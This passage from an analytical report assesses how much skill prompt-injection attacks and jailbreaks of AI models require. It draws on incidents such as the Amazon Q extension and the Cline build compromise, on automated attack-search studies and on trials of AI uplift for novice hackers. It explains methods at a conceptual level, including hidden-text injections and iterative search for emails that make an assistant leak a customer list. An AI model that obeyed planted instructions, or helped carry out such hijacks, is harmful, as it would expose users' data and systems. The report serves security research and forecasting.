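Buyers don't need to know how to write an injection or hide it in a file, but they still have to do most of the other tasks, such as finding people whose assistants can send files and turning stolen data into money. If Anna's rival bought the email generator for $150 a month, he would mainly get two sentences he could write himself and a way to hide them in white text.

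Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes the decline of a similar market, for WormGPT and other chatbots sold specifically for crime. Users on criminal forums found the chatbots technically weak, and most buyers were low-skilled criminals. A breach of WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. This is evidence of considerable demand for criminal AI tools among people with little skill. But since so many people bought chatbots that users found weak, sales of injection generators wouldn't prove that the generators work.

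Criminals can also hire skilled help. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum posts from people who want to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. These posts concern criminal uses of AI in general, not only prompt injection.

Criminals have also used injection in ways that don't require an agent with valuable tools. Check Point Research reports phishing campaigns that use invisible text to try to get emails past AI filters to the people they are meant to deceive. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI system that reviews ads approve it. In both cases the criminals still made their money from people, and used injection only to help deliver an ordinary scam.

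### A fivefold rise in detections

In data that Check Point Research collects through its own security products, injection detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of observed prompts. The full report limits this rise to "long payloads"; the detection rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. The report's chart shows a median rate, but it is unclear what the median is taken over.

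It is also unclear what the 1 per cent is a share of. The text describes it as a share of everything the company observed, but the chart has separate rates for long and short payloads, which suggests it may be a share of long prompts only. If one prompt in ten were long, a 1 per cent rate among long prompts would be 0.1 per cent of all prompts.

Every detection rate counts text that a program flagged as suspicious. That text could be a criminal's attack, but it could also be a company's test of its own agent, a website's note to AI scrapers or an article about prompt injection. When Khodayari and colleagues checked the phrases their search had matched in the web archive, 57 per cent were not injections. Google also had false positives. In Microsoft's email contest, the organizers' detectors together flagged 10 per cent of ordinary business emails, so false alarms alone could produce a rate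 of 1 per cent.

A steady rate of false alarms wouldn't explain a fivefold rise, but a change in the text the detectors scan might. Check Point Research notes that prompts got longer as companies adopted agents, because agents take in whole web pages and documents. Longer prompts contain more text that could trigger a detector. The company sees the rise as consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat. That may be right, but the rise is also consistent with agents reading more of the web, including its thousands of pranks and notices to bots.

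Even a correct detection of a real attack shows only that someone tried. The detector may have blocked the attack, or the model may have ignored it. These figures therefore can't show how many victims there were, if any.

### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q is an AI coding agent that programmers can add to their editor as an extension. In July 2025, an official release contained a prompt telling the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub access token in Amazon's build system that had more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process included it automatically.

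The compromised version was available for two days, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon's investigation found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the attacker claimed they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", and SC Media repeats a further claim that the code was defective on purpose. The syntax error could have been deliberate or a mistake.

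The attacker gained access entirely through ordinary hacking. The prompt was only the payload, and it reached the agent as part of the agent's own software, not in a web page or email. Someone able to change that software could have added conventional code to delete the files without using the agent. The incident is therefore poor evidence about the skill needed for prompt injection, though discussions of attacks on agents often mention it.

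### The Cline package

Prompt injection contributed to the compromise of Cline, another coding agent, in early 2026. Cline's developers used an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, and the title of each report went directly into the agent's prompt. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs what happened from public records.

The researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness and reported it to Cline on 1 January. He received no reply to this or to several later messages. He had also tested his attack on a public copy of the project, where anyone could read the text.

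On 28 January, someone else filed a bug report with the real project and copied Khan's text into the title. The agent followed the instruction and installed a package containing the attacker's code. The rest of the attack was ordinary hacking. The code tampered with files that Cline's build system reused between jobs, and a nightly job that loaded those files leaked the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

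Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent about half an hour later. But on 17 February the attacker used the stolen credentials to publish a new version of Cline. For eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they hadn't asked for.

The incident became widely known through headlines like LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The 4,000 is roughly the number of downloads, and one developer or automated system can download a package several times. The bug report's title compromised only Cline's build system, but the package reached other people's computers through the stolen credentials.

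The attacker needed no skill to write the injection, one of the six tasks, because they copied Khan's. Stealing the credentials took a good understanding of how software projects build and publish their code. The attacker evidently had that kind of knowledge, because a day earlier the same account had attacked a test project of the software company New Relic with a conventional technique that involved no AI. A beginner could also have copied the injection, but would probably have got stuck on another of the six tasks, turning the hijack into gain.

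Bargury concludes with high confidence that the attacker was a bug bounty hunter. New Relic had set up its project for such people to test, and the package Cline's users received was harmless in itself. If Bargury is right, this attacker was not trying to make money. The attacker who targeted Amazon also claimed not to be. In both incidents, a criminal with the same access could have done much more damage.

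### Top risk, few incidents

On 4 August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again named prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used only the number of recorded incidents.

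According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' opinions counted for about 75 per cent of OWASP's ranking and incident data for 25 per cent. The incident data came from 7,714 records in public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These records are an imperfect count of attacks, because a vulnerability can enter a database without anyone exploiting it. An injection that leaked customer data might also appear under data leaks, which ranked second.

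Other sources also report that known victims are rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number at a handful in May 2026. But researchers have found many exploitable flaws in popular agents. Several things could explain why so few of these flaws have led to known attacks.

### Why there are so few known victims

OWASP argues that fewer successful attacks reach public databases because security teams work hard, and effectively, to stop injection. Models do resist the attacks now found on the web. In tests, 22 of 26 refused to pay the scammer in Zscaler's study, and most models ignored nearly all of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues studied. But these attacks were crude. Software that revised failed injections did far better in the *BrowseSafe++* tests.

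If defences were the main reason, there should be many serious attacks that failed. Google found few on the public web, which suggests that most capable criminals haven't tried, at least not there. Companies that filter email for AI assistants could better test OWASP's explanation by publishing how many of the attacks they block are malicious and well made.

Low payoff may be one reason criminals haven't tried. Google says hijacked AI systems were poor targets because they often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. The fake licence page charges $3, so it would need 50 payments to bring in $150, the monthly price of the cheapest injection generator. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the page's low price may be deliberate, to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. If so, those limits also keep profits down. But the coding agent at Cline gave an attacker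 a route to thousands of installations, so low payoff can't explain why criminals have left similar agents alone.

On the web, it is hard to get an injection in front of a suitable agent, and Zscaler's scammer may have built ten sites to improve the odds that such an agent would find one. Email is easier to deliver, but the attacker has to know whose assistant can do something useful. The injection works only if the recipient's assistant reads the email and has the right permissions, whereas ordinary phishing can work on anyone with an inbox. This will become less of an obstacle as more people use such assistants.

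Criminals also have easier ways to make money. Proofpoint speculates that they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well, and their behaviour supports this. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that Check Point Research studied, had listed more than 330 victims by May 2026 without needing to hijack AI agents. Even criminals who target AI systems often use conventional methods. In one campaign, they collected login details for AI services and other accounts from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally exposed online.

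The best-supported of these explanations are that criminals have easier options and that the payoff is low. Neither depends on how hard prompt injection is, so attacks could be rare even if they take little skill. Both conditions could also change without attackers becoming more capable, for example if companies gave many more agents access to money. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated for this reason, and because AI is making them cheaper to carry out.

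Attacks may also be more common than they seem. The bug report that started the Cline compromise was on a public website, but its role became known only three weeks later, when Bargury investigated a package that had already gone out to users. The attacker had closed the report within minutes and changed its title to "user error". In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, many hijacks left no sign in the agent's reply to its user. According to Check Point Research, when attackers used AI to run break-ins, the AI's role came to light mostly through the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not through the victim's defences.

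Poor detection is more likely to hide data theft than payment fraud. People tend to notice missing money eventually, even if they don't know that an injection caused the loss, so large-scale payment fraud through agents would probably have led to complaints by now. The theft of a customer list is harder to notice because the owner still has the original. If the rival's email had worked on Anna's assistant and he had deleted the traces, she might never have had a reason to investigate.

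## Automated search for attacks that work

In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, injections taken mostly from live web pages rarely worked until a program revised them. If a program can do the revising, an attacker who can pay for the computing may not need to be good at writing attacks.

These programs repeatedly propose an attack, test it on the target, score the result, and use the best attempts as the starting point for the next round. Anna's rival could use one without understanding why the attack it found worked. He could open his own account with the company that sells her assistant, fill it with invented customers, and let the program email the assistant overnight until one of the emails made it hand over the list.

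### Searching for ways to hijack an agent

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested this approach on simulated agents that handled email, bank payments, travel bookings and team chat. Each of the 80 test cases paired an ordinary user request with a harmful action the attacker wanted, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out that action.

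The researchers compared two search methods. In TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), one language model writes several injections, another scores the agent's responses, and the first then writes variations on the injections that scored best. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) surrounds the attacker's request with 30 tokens, usually gibberish, and keeps replacing them. It uses the target's internal weights to calculate which replacements should help, so it works directly only on models that anyone can download.

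With each method, the researchers searched both for texts tailored to one test case and for templates that would work across many.

| Method | Success on Qwen3-4B (%) | Success on GPT-5 (%) | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, tailored text | 44.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| TAP, template | 45.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| GCG, tailored text | 23.0 | under 1 | 1.5 |
| GCG, template | 24.1 | under 1 | 21.9 |

The hours are for one high-end Nvidia chip. For GPT-5, the researchers had to reuse GCG texts made on smaller open models.

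GCG requires the most knowledge of machine learning but did much worse overall, so attackers without that knowledge aren't at much of a disadvantage. Its calculations may not help. When the researchers picked replacement tokens at random in part of the test, about 33 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 25 per cent for standard GCG. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whose attacks beat 12 published defences, also found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that gradient methods like GCG were less effective at hijacking agents than other automated methods or human-guided attacks.

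The TAP templates are more worrying, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to know what the user will ask the agent to do. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, they worked almost as well on travel bookings, which weren't used in the search, as on the kinds of task that were. On GPT-5 they never worked on travel bookings. GPT-5 still had some weak spots despite the low average success rate. When the researchers ran four separate searches for a template, at least one attack succeeded in 30 per cent of the test cases.

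Success also depended on which model wrote the injections. The table shows results with GPT-5 as the writer. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, templates succeeded only 10.7 per cent of the time against Qwen3-4B and 0.4 per cent against GPT-5. An attacker can switch to a better model without learning anything new, as long as that model doesn't refuse. About 47 per cent of GPT-5-mini's searches ended in a refusal or an empty text, until the researchers changed their set-up and reduced this to 23 per cent.

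These researchers were far from novices. They adapted public code, gave the writing model a list of known strategies, and assumed that the attacker knew how the agent worked. Their program also saw the agent's full response to every attempt. The study is good evidence that software can write attacks once specialists have set it up, but not that a beginner could set it up. A program with better scoring might do more damage, though, because only 29 per cent of the attacks on GPT-5 that the scoring model rated as successful had worked.

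An attacker who can't experiment on the target might practise on a free model instead. Hofer and colleagues tested this with GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The texts succeeded 22 to 36 per cent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that access to the target remains a real barrier. Access may matter less for attacks in ordinary language, which they didn't include in this comparison, and some of the attacks people wrote for Gray Swan's contests did transfer widely. *AutoPI* (2026) mentions a newer method that succeeds against leading models by training its attacker on increasingly robust targets.

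### What an expert adds to blind search

The clearest comparison between expertise and computing comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. It tested jailbreaks of models without tools, not hijacked agents.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, without using the results of earlier tries, so it was even simpler than the loop described above. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers called a combination universal if it got harmful help with at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

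| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | 63 | 18 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert tries | 385 | 231 |
| Expert's success rate per try, relative to random | 12 times | 26 times |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 |

The researchers counted each combination as one try and tested it on at least 40 requests. Neither the program nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

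On the two weaker models, the expert's advantage was large but not worth much money. Random search on Grok 4.5 needed about 16 tries per universal jailbreak, compared with 1.3 for the expert. Those 16 tries cost only $58, so an expert could have saved at most $58 for an attacker who wanted one jailbreak and already had the toolkit. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most an expert could have saved was $278. Many experts would charge more than that for a day's work. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several fields.

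Much of the expert's skill lay in leaving out building blocks that had no effect or made the attack worse, which the random combinations often included. Software could probably learn to leave them out too, since the results of the random search already show which blocks help.

The expert and the program also tended to succeed against the same models and in the same fields. The researchers ranked the ten combinations of the two weak models and five fields by each attacker's success rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't find new ones.

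That is a fair description of this test, but the test's design made that outcome likely. The expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the program and divide the tries evenly among 23 core strategies. The researchers also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses. A specialist who could invent a technique, or refine one over several days, might find weaknesses that no combination of these blocks would expose. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team broke the safeguards of every leading model it tested, though this had become much harder. His results are a reason not to treat a failed random search as proof of safety, though they don't prove that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can be broken, because the models he mentions are older.

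### What the price leaves out

The $58 pays for using the model, not for the work of building the toolkit. The report lists 11 technical contributors. They took most of the 67 building blocks from published research, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few themselves. They usually had to adapt what they found, because AI companies tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks.

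FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a Google search. Even if the ideas are that easy to find, someone would still have to turn them into working versions, write the software that combines them and find a way to score the results. The researchers needed 360 test requests and three automated graders, which they checked against 600 human-labelled responses.

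Scoring would be easier for Anna's rival, because an amateur can see whether a customer list has arrived in his inbox but may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about chemistry is correct.

Even for someone with the toolkit, the cost of a jailbreak depends on how it is calculated. The announcement gives a cost of $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5, averaged over all the jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding just one jailbreak and confirming that it was reliable, correcting for near-duplicates. An attacker would spend $206 if he first screened each combination on a few requests, and $954 if he tested every combination in full. Knowing to screen first therefore cuts the cost by more than three quarters, but software can easily include this step.

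An amateur could afford any of these three amounts. But the announcement overstates what the money buys. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested, but the full report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimate that an attacker using this method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That minimum mostly reflects the size of the experiment. They give the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they also found no universal jailbreak. After 1,000 randomly chosen combinations have failed, up to 0.3 per cent of all combinations could still work, at 95 per cent confidence. With more than 100 million combinations, the number of working jailbreaks could be anywhere from zero to about 300,000.

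The price is a useful measure of the minimum skill needed only for attackers who already have the toolkit. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their figures compare how hard different models are to jailbreak, and don't give an absolute price for attackers without it. If someone published a similar toolkit, other attackers would need only the skill to run it and the money to pay the bill.

### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

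Automated search can produce thousands of successful injections, but many may be the same attack in different words. This matters to developers, who collect such attacks and retrain their agents to resist them.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares RL-Hammer with PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), two programs that train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they succeed. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 69 per cent of 560 practice cases and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

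The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method worked in 47.5 per cent of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 27.5 per cent against the other copy. They repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

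The experiment had only 40 test cases, so the main difference is 19 failures against 11, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. In the other three set-ups, the two collections differed by only one or two cases, and one of those differences favoured PISmith. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually makes the defence worse.

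He and colleagues suspect that the programs find a trick that works and keep reusing it. To test this, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection and measured how well the strategies collected so far could explain a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds, even though PISmith kept adding successful attacks.

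The separate attacks all came from one family, so even a varied collection would have scored badly if it lacked that family's trick. But there is other evidence of repetition. RL-Hammer includes an optional reward for variety, and its developers reported that the program could earn it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. According to *AutoPI*, most earlier programs of this kind optimize for success and few queries, and don't measure variety directly.

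He and colleagues built a program that earns an extra reward only when a successful attack uses an unfamiliar strategy. It scored about 0.6 on the same scale and collected 8,299 working injections, more than either rival. After the same retraining, the model failed in 20 per cent of the test cases. This collection was larger as well as more varied, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

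Repetition is much less of a problem for an attacker, who may need only one trick that works, just as Anna's rival needs only one email. But if all 7,132 injections rely on a few tricks, a developer who blocks those tricks stops nearly all of the injections. Forecasters should therefore be careful with counts of machine-made attacks, which may be a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses an agent has.

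### When money can replace skill

Attackers can use money in place of skill at writing attacks when weaknesses are common and tries are cheap. He et al. ran a search that could make up to 248 attempts per test case. It succeeded in 92.5 per cent of cases against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 70 per cent against Qwen3.6-27B. A small open model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, so the attacker didn't need a person to write them or access to a leading model.

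After the researchers retrained the two target models with their full method, the same search succeeded in 10 and 5 per cent of cases. The defence had little effect on ordinary work. Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8 per cent of its normal tasks, down from 93.8 per cent. An attacker with more money could run the search for longer, but might never find a working attack for many of the remaining cases. Expertise could matter more against the retrained models, because the search used standard instructions and a specialist might know how to adapt them to the new defence.

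Current models still differ widely in how easy they are to attack. In a public contest in November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, people succeeded in 11.4 per cent of attempts on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 0.3 per cent on GPT-6.1 Terra. Someone who wants a jailbreak can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak among those capable enough to help, so the difficulty of attacking that model matters most. Anna's rival can't choose, because he has to attack whichever model her assistant uses. A criminal who would accept any florist's customer list can look for assistants that run on models that are easy to attack.

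A limit on flagged messages would also end most automated searches early when they run on a company's servers. But if Anna's assistant runs on a model that anyone can download, the rival can run the search on his own computer, where no provider can see his failures or limit his attempts. He would then need to send Anna only the email that worked on his copy, though it might still fail if her assistant has filters or instructions that the copy lacked.

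## AI help for inexperienced attackers

Anna's rival could run the attack himself instead of setting up a search program, and ask an AI system for help whenever he got stuck. His uplift is how much this help improves his results.

### How to measure uplift

To measure how much AI helps inexperienced attackers, researchers have to compare groups, because the same person can't attack a target for the first time both with and without AI. For attacks on agents, they would recruit people with no experience, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and give everyone the same agents to attack and the same amount of time. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might already be more capable or more motivated than the rest.

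The group without AI should still be able to search the web, as real attackers can. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this design for laboratory work, randomly assigning novices to an AI group or an internet group for eight weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and AI models working alone. Including experts shows how much of the skill gap AI closes, and testing the models alone shows whether the novices add anything.

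Whether AI appears to give novices or experts more uplift can depend on whether researchers report the relative or the absolute increase. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5 to 15 per cent and experts' from 50 to 70 per cent. The novices' rate triples while the experts' rises by only 40 per cent, but the experts gain 20 percentage points and the novices gain 10.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind for attacks on AI agents. In the closest study of beginners, the 2024 study on jailbreaking GPT-3.5, access to ChatGPT made no significant difference, but the ChatGPT they used was far weaker than today's models. The better trials are all about conventional hacking.

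### Trials in conventional hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research institution. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three chains of challenges, each covering an attack from start to finish. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

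Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. The estimates were generally not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference, because a trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. If half of the participants were novices, each novice group had only about 39 people, and the margin of error on an 18-point difference would be roughly 20 points either way.

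AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to keep going. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so if AI enabled some slower people to finish, these figures understate how much time it saved.

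The chatbots in the trial were out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge into their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same.

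That is plausible, but no novices took part in this second test, and a beginner might not realise that a process had hung. Nobody was defending the targets, either. Some of the times and costs may also be too low, because one model benefited from progress that another had already made on a target.

Even so, the contrast with the trial shows how quickly such results go out of date. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial and its publication. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have improved even faster.

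*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent randomised trial, did give people an agent. It studied penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people into pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network and earned points for each security finding.

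The people with AI averaged 66 points, and those without it averaged 27. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found something on the internal network, which outsiders couldn't reach directly, compared with 3 of the 20 without AI. But the highest score, 158, went to someone without AI.

All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, so few of them can have been complete beginners. This makes the trial good evidence that AI helps people who already know something about hacking.

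The researchers also let the agent attack the network once by itself. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never reached the internal network. The researchers take this as a sign that going deeper is difficult without a person, but a single failure is weak evidence, since 7 of the 20 people with AI didn't reach it either. The participants' frequent interventions are better evidence. They intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, and in nearly half of these interventions they told the agent what to do next, which a novice might not have known how to do.

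### A contest in which players had an AI assistant

Someone who knows little about hacking might make up for it by being good at using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* examines this in a 24-hour university contest with 17 challenges. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and could use an assistant running on Claude models.

Among participants with low contest skill but high AI skill, 64 per cent reached intermediate to high scores and 91 per cent solved several challenges. People with high skill in both did best, and most people with high skill in neither solved one challenge or none.

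The first two percentages would fit 7 and 10 people out of 11, but a group of 11 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The paper classes 22 participants as having low AI skill, only three of whom had high contest skill, so 19 had low skill in both. Since 22 participants had low contest skill overall, only three could have combined it with high AI skill. The percentages may be based on a different cut-off.

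The measure of AI skill is a bigger problem. Participants reported how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, and more than five counted as high skill. The result therefore shows that people who had solved such challenges with AI before could do it again. The study didn't assign participants to work with or without AI, so it can't measure uplift.

The chat logs are more useful because they record how people used the assistant. Participants with high AI skill succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they worked on with it, compared with 27 per cent for those with low skill. Some of the weakest players kept giving the assistant the whole challenge and hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13 per cent of the time. But one player with no experience asked the assistant for explanations, used them in the next task, and got the second-highest score among the complete beginners.

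The researchers also ran 12 autonomous set-ups on the same challenges. The best would have come second among the human teams, at a cost of about $95. The models could evidently do more than many players got them to do. If poor prompts were holding novices back, agents that need fewer prompts should help them more than chatbots do.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

In *Why the Best Researchers Are Thriving in the Age of AI*, published by HackerOne, Miller argues the opposite, that AI makes experienced researchers faster at the right things and inexperienced ones faster at the wrong things. Her example is the researcher Hacktus, who has earned over $1 million in bug bounties. An agent now takes about fifteen minutes to do work that used to take him three or four hours. He decides which of its leads are dangerous and proves that an attack is possible.

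This is a marketing profile of one very successful person, and it has no data on novices. It does show that good judgement about where to look doesn't always come from security training. A friend of Hacktus with no security background found a serious flaw by asking how someone might use a system in an unintended way.

The many weak bug bounty reports fit Miller's argument, but the experiments are mostly evidence against it. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two unfamiliar programs did. Each person had AI help with one program, chosen at random. The help raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98 per cent, to roughly the experts' level. Experts gained little, and the AI's false claims about vulnerabilities sometimes set them back.

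The novices in that study had used AI for this type of work before, so they weren't typical members of the public. Understanding a program is only one part of attacking it. RAND's trial also found a larger gain for novices, but its estimates were too uncertain to be conclusive.

Both sides can cite Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, which compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 contest. The table shows how many times better the AI teams did.

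| Teams compared | Solve rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The advantage of AI is smallest among the best teams when measured by solve rate, but largest among them when measured by speed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) favoured the reading based on speed, but its headline goes too far. About 73 per cent of the AI teams that attempted a challenge solved at least one, compared with 46 per cent of the human teams.

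Neither column is a good measure of who gains more from AI. The ranks are based on results in the contest itself, so a team of novices that did well because of AI would count among the best teams. Teams also chose whether to use AI. Finally, solve rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so if the best human teams solve 60 per cent of the challenges, no other group can solve more than 1.67 times as many.

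AI probably helps novices more than it helps experts on a well-defined task, at least in relative terms. Miller's argument is more convincing when an attacker has to decide what is worth trying. Basque and colleagues told their participants which programs to study, so their experiment didn't test that case.

### Criminals with little skill

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes the best-documented case of a low-skilled criminal using AI. A Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in early 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write tools, but the break-ins were simple, using login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords.

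Amazon could judge the attacker's skill because the attacker had left plans and notes on a public server. The notes record repeated failures against systems that were up to date or well protected. AI produced accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't fix failed attacks or adapt when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to easier targets. AI seems to have increased the scale of the attacks more than their sophistication. Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. That included the ability to run standard hacking tools, so the attacker wasn't a complete beginner.

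Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In one of its cases, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to target 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, partly through an undocumented WordPress flaw. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a case of "no-code malware", in which someone sold AI-generated ransomware.

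The activist's campaign is strong evidence of what one person can do with AI, but it doesn't show how much of it the activist could have done unaided. Some other attackers in the report clearly had training. One espionage group included two students from a university computing department, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked at a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

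Users' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and accounted for about 8 per cent of its variation. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do dangerous things. But Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who gave an agent a task without technical detail could look like a beginner, which would weaken the correlation.

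### New attackers or existing ones

None of these reports counts how many people took up hacking because of AI. Many of the criminals Anthropic describes were already active. Several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment.

Another criminal had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms, and then turned to AI companies. The criminal planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing, which then revealed the vendor's login credentials, including keys to several companies' models. The criminal used the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets, and later tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. This is one of the few known cases in which a criminal gained something valuable through prompt injection. It was part of a larger operation by someone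 who already knew how to break into companies and extort them.

Bug bounties might reveal newcomers more easily, since researchers there have less reason to hide. Reports to Wordfence grew by 453 per cent between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, by which time about 66 per cent involved AI. For every 100 reports in October, there were therefore 553 by the spring, of which about 188 involved no AI.

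So reports without AI also nearly doubled. If existing researchers had merely switched to AI, the number of these reports should have fallen. New people may have joined, existing researchers may have spent more time looking, or some may have used AI without disclosing it. Wordfence could narrow this down by publishing how many people were reporting for the first time and how many of them used AI.

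RAND found that AI helped novices most at the start. This is a reason to expect some new attackers, because people who would once have given up on the first step may now continue. But the study's participants had signed up for legal research, so the results can't show how many people would go on to commit a crime.

### What AI can do in an attack on an agent

AI has already helped attackers with work similar to each of the six tasks in an attack on an agent. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's 2026 cases, except the one for writing, which Hofer and colleagues tested in simulations.

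| Task | What AI has done | What could still stop a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Scanned the internet for exposed systems | Finding out whose agent can do something useful |
| Learning its tools and context | Mapped networks and tested stolen logins | In-house agents that outsiders can't use |
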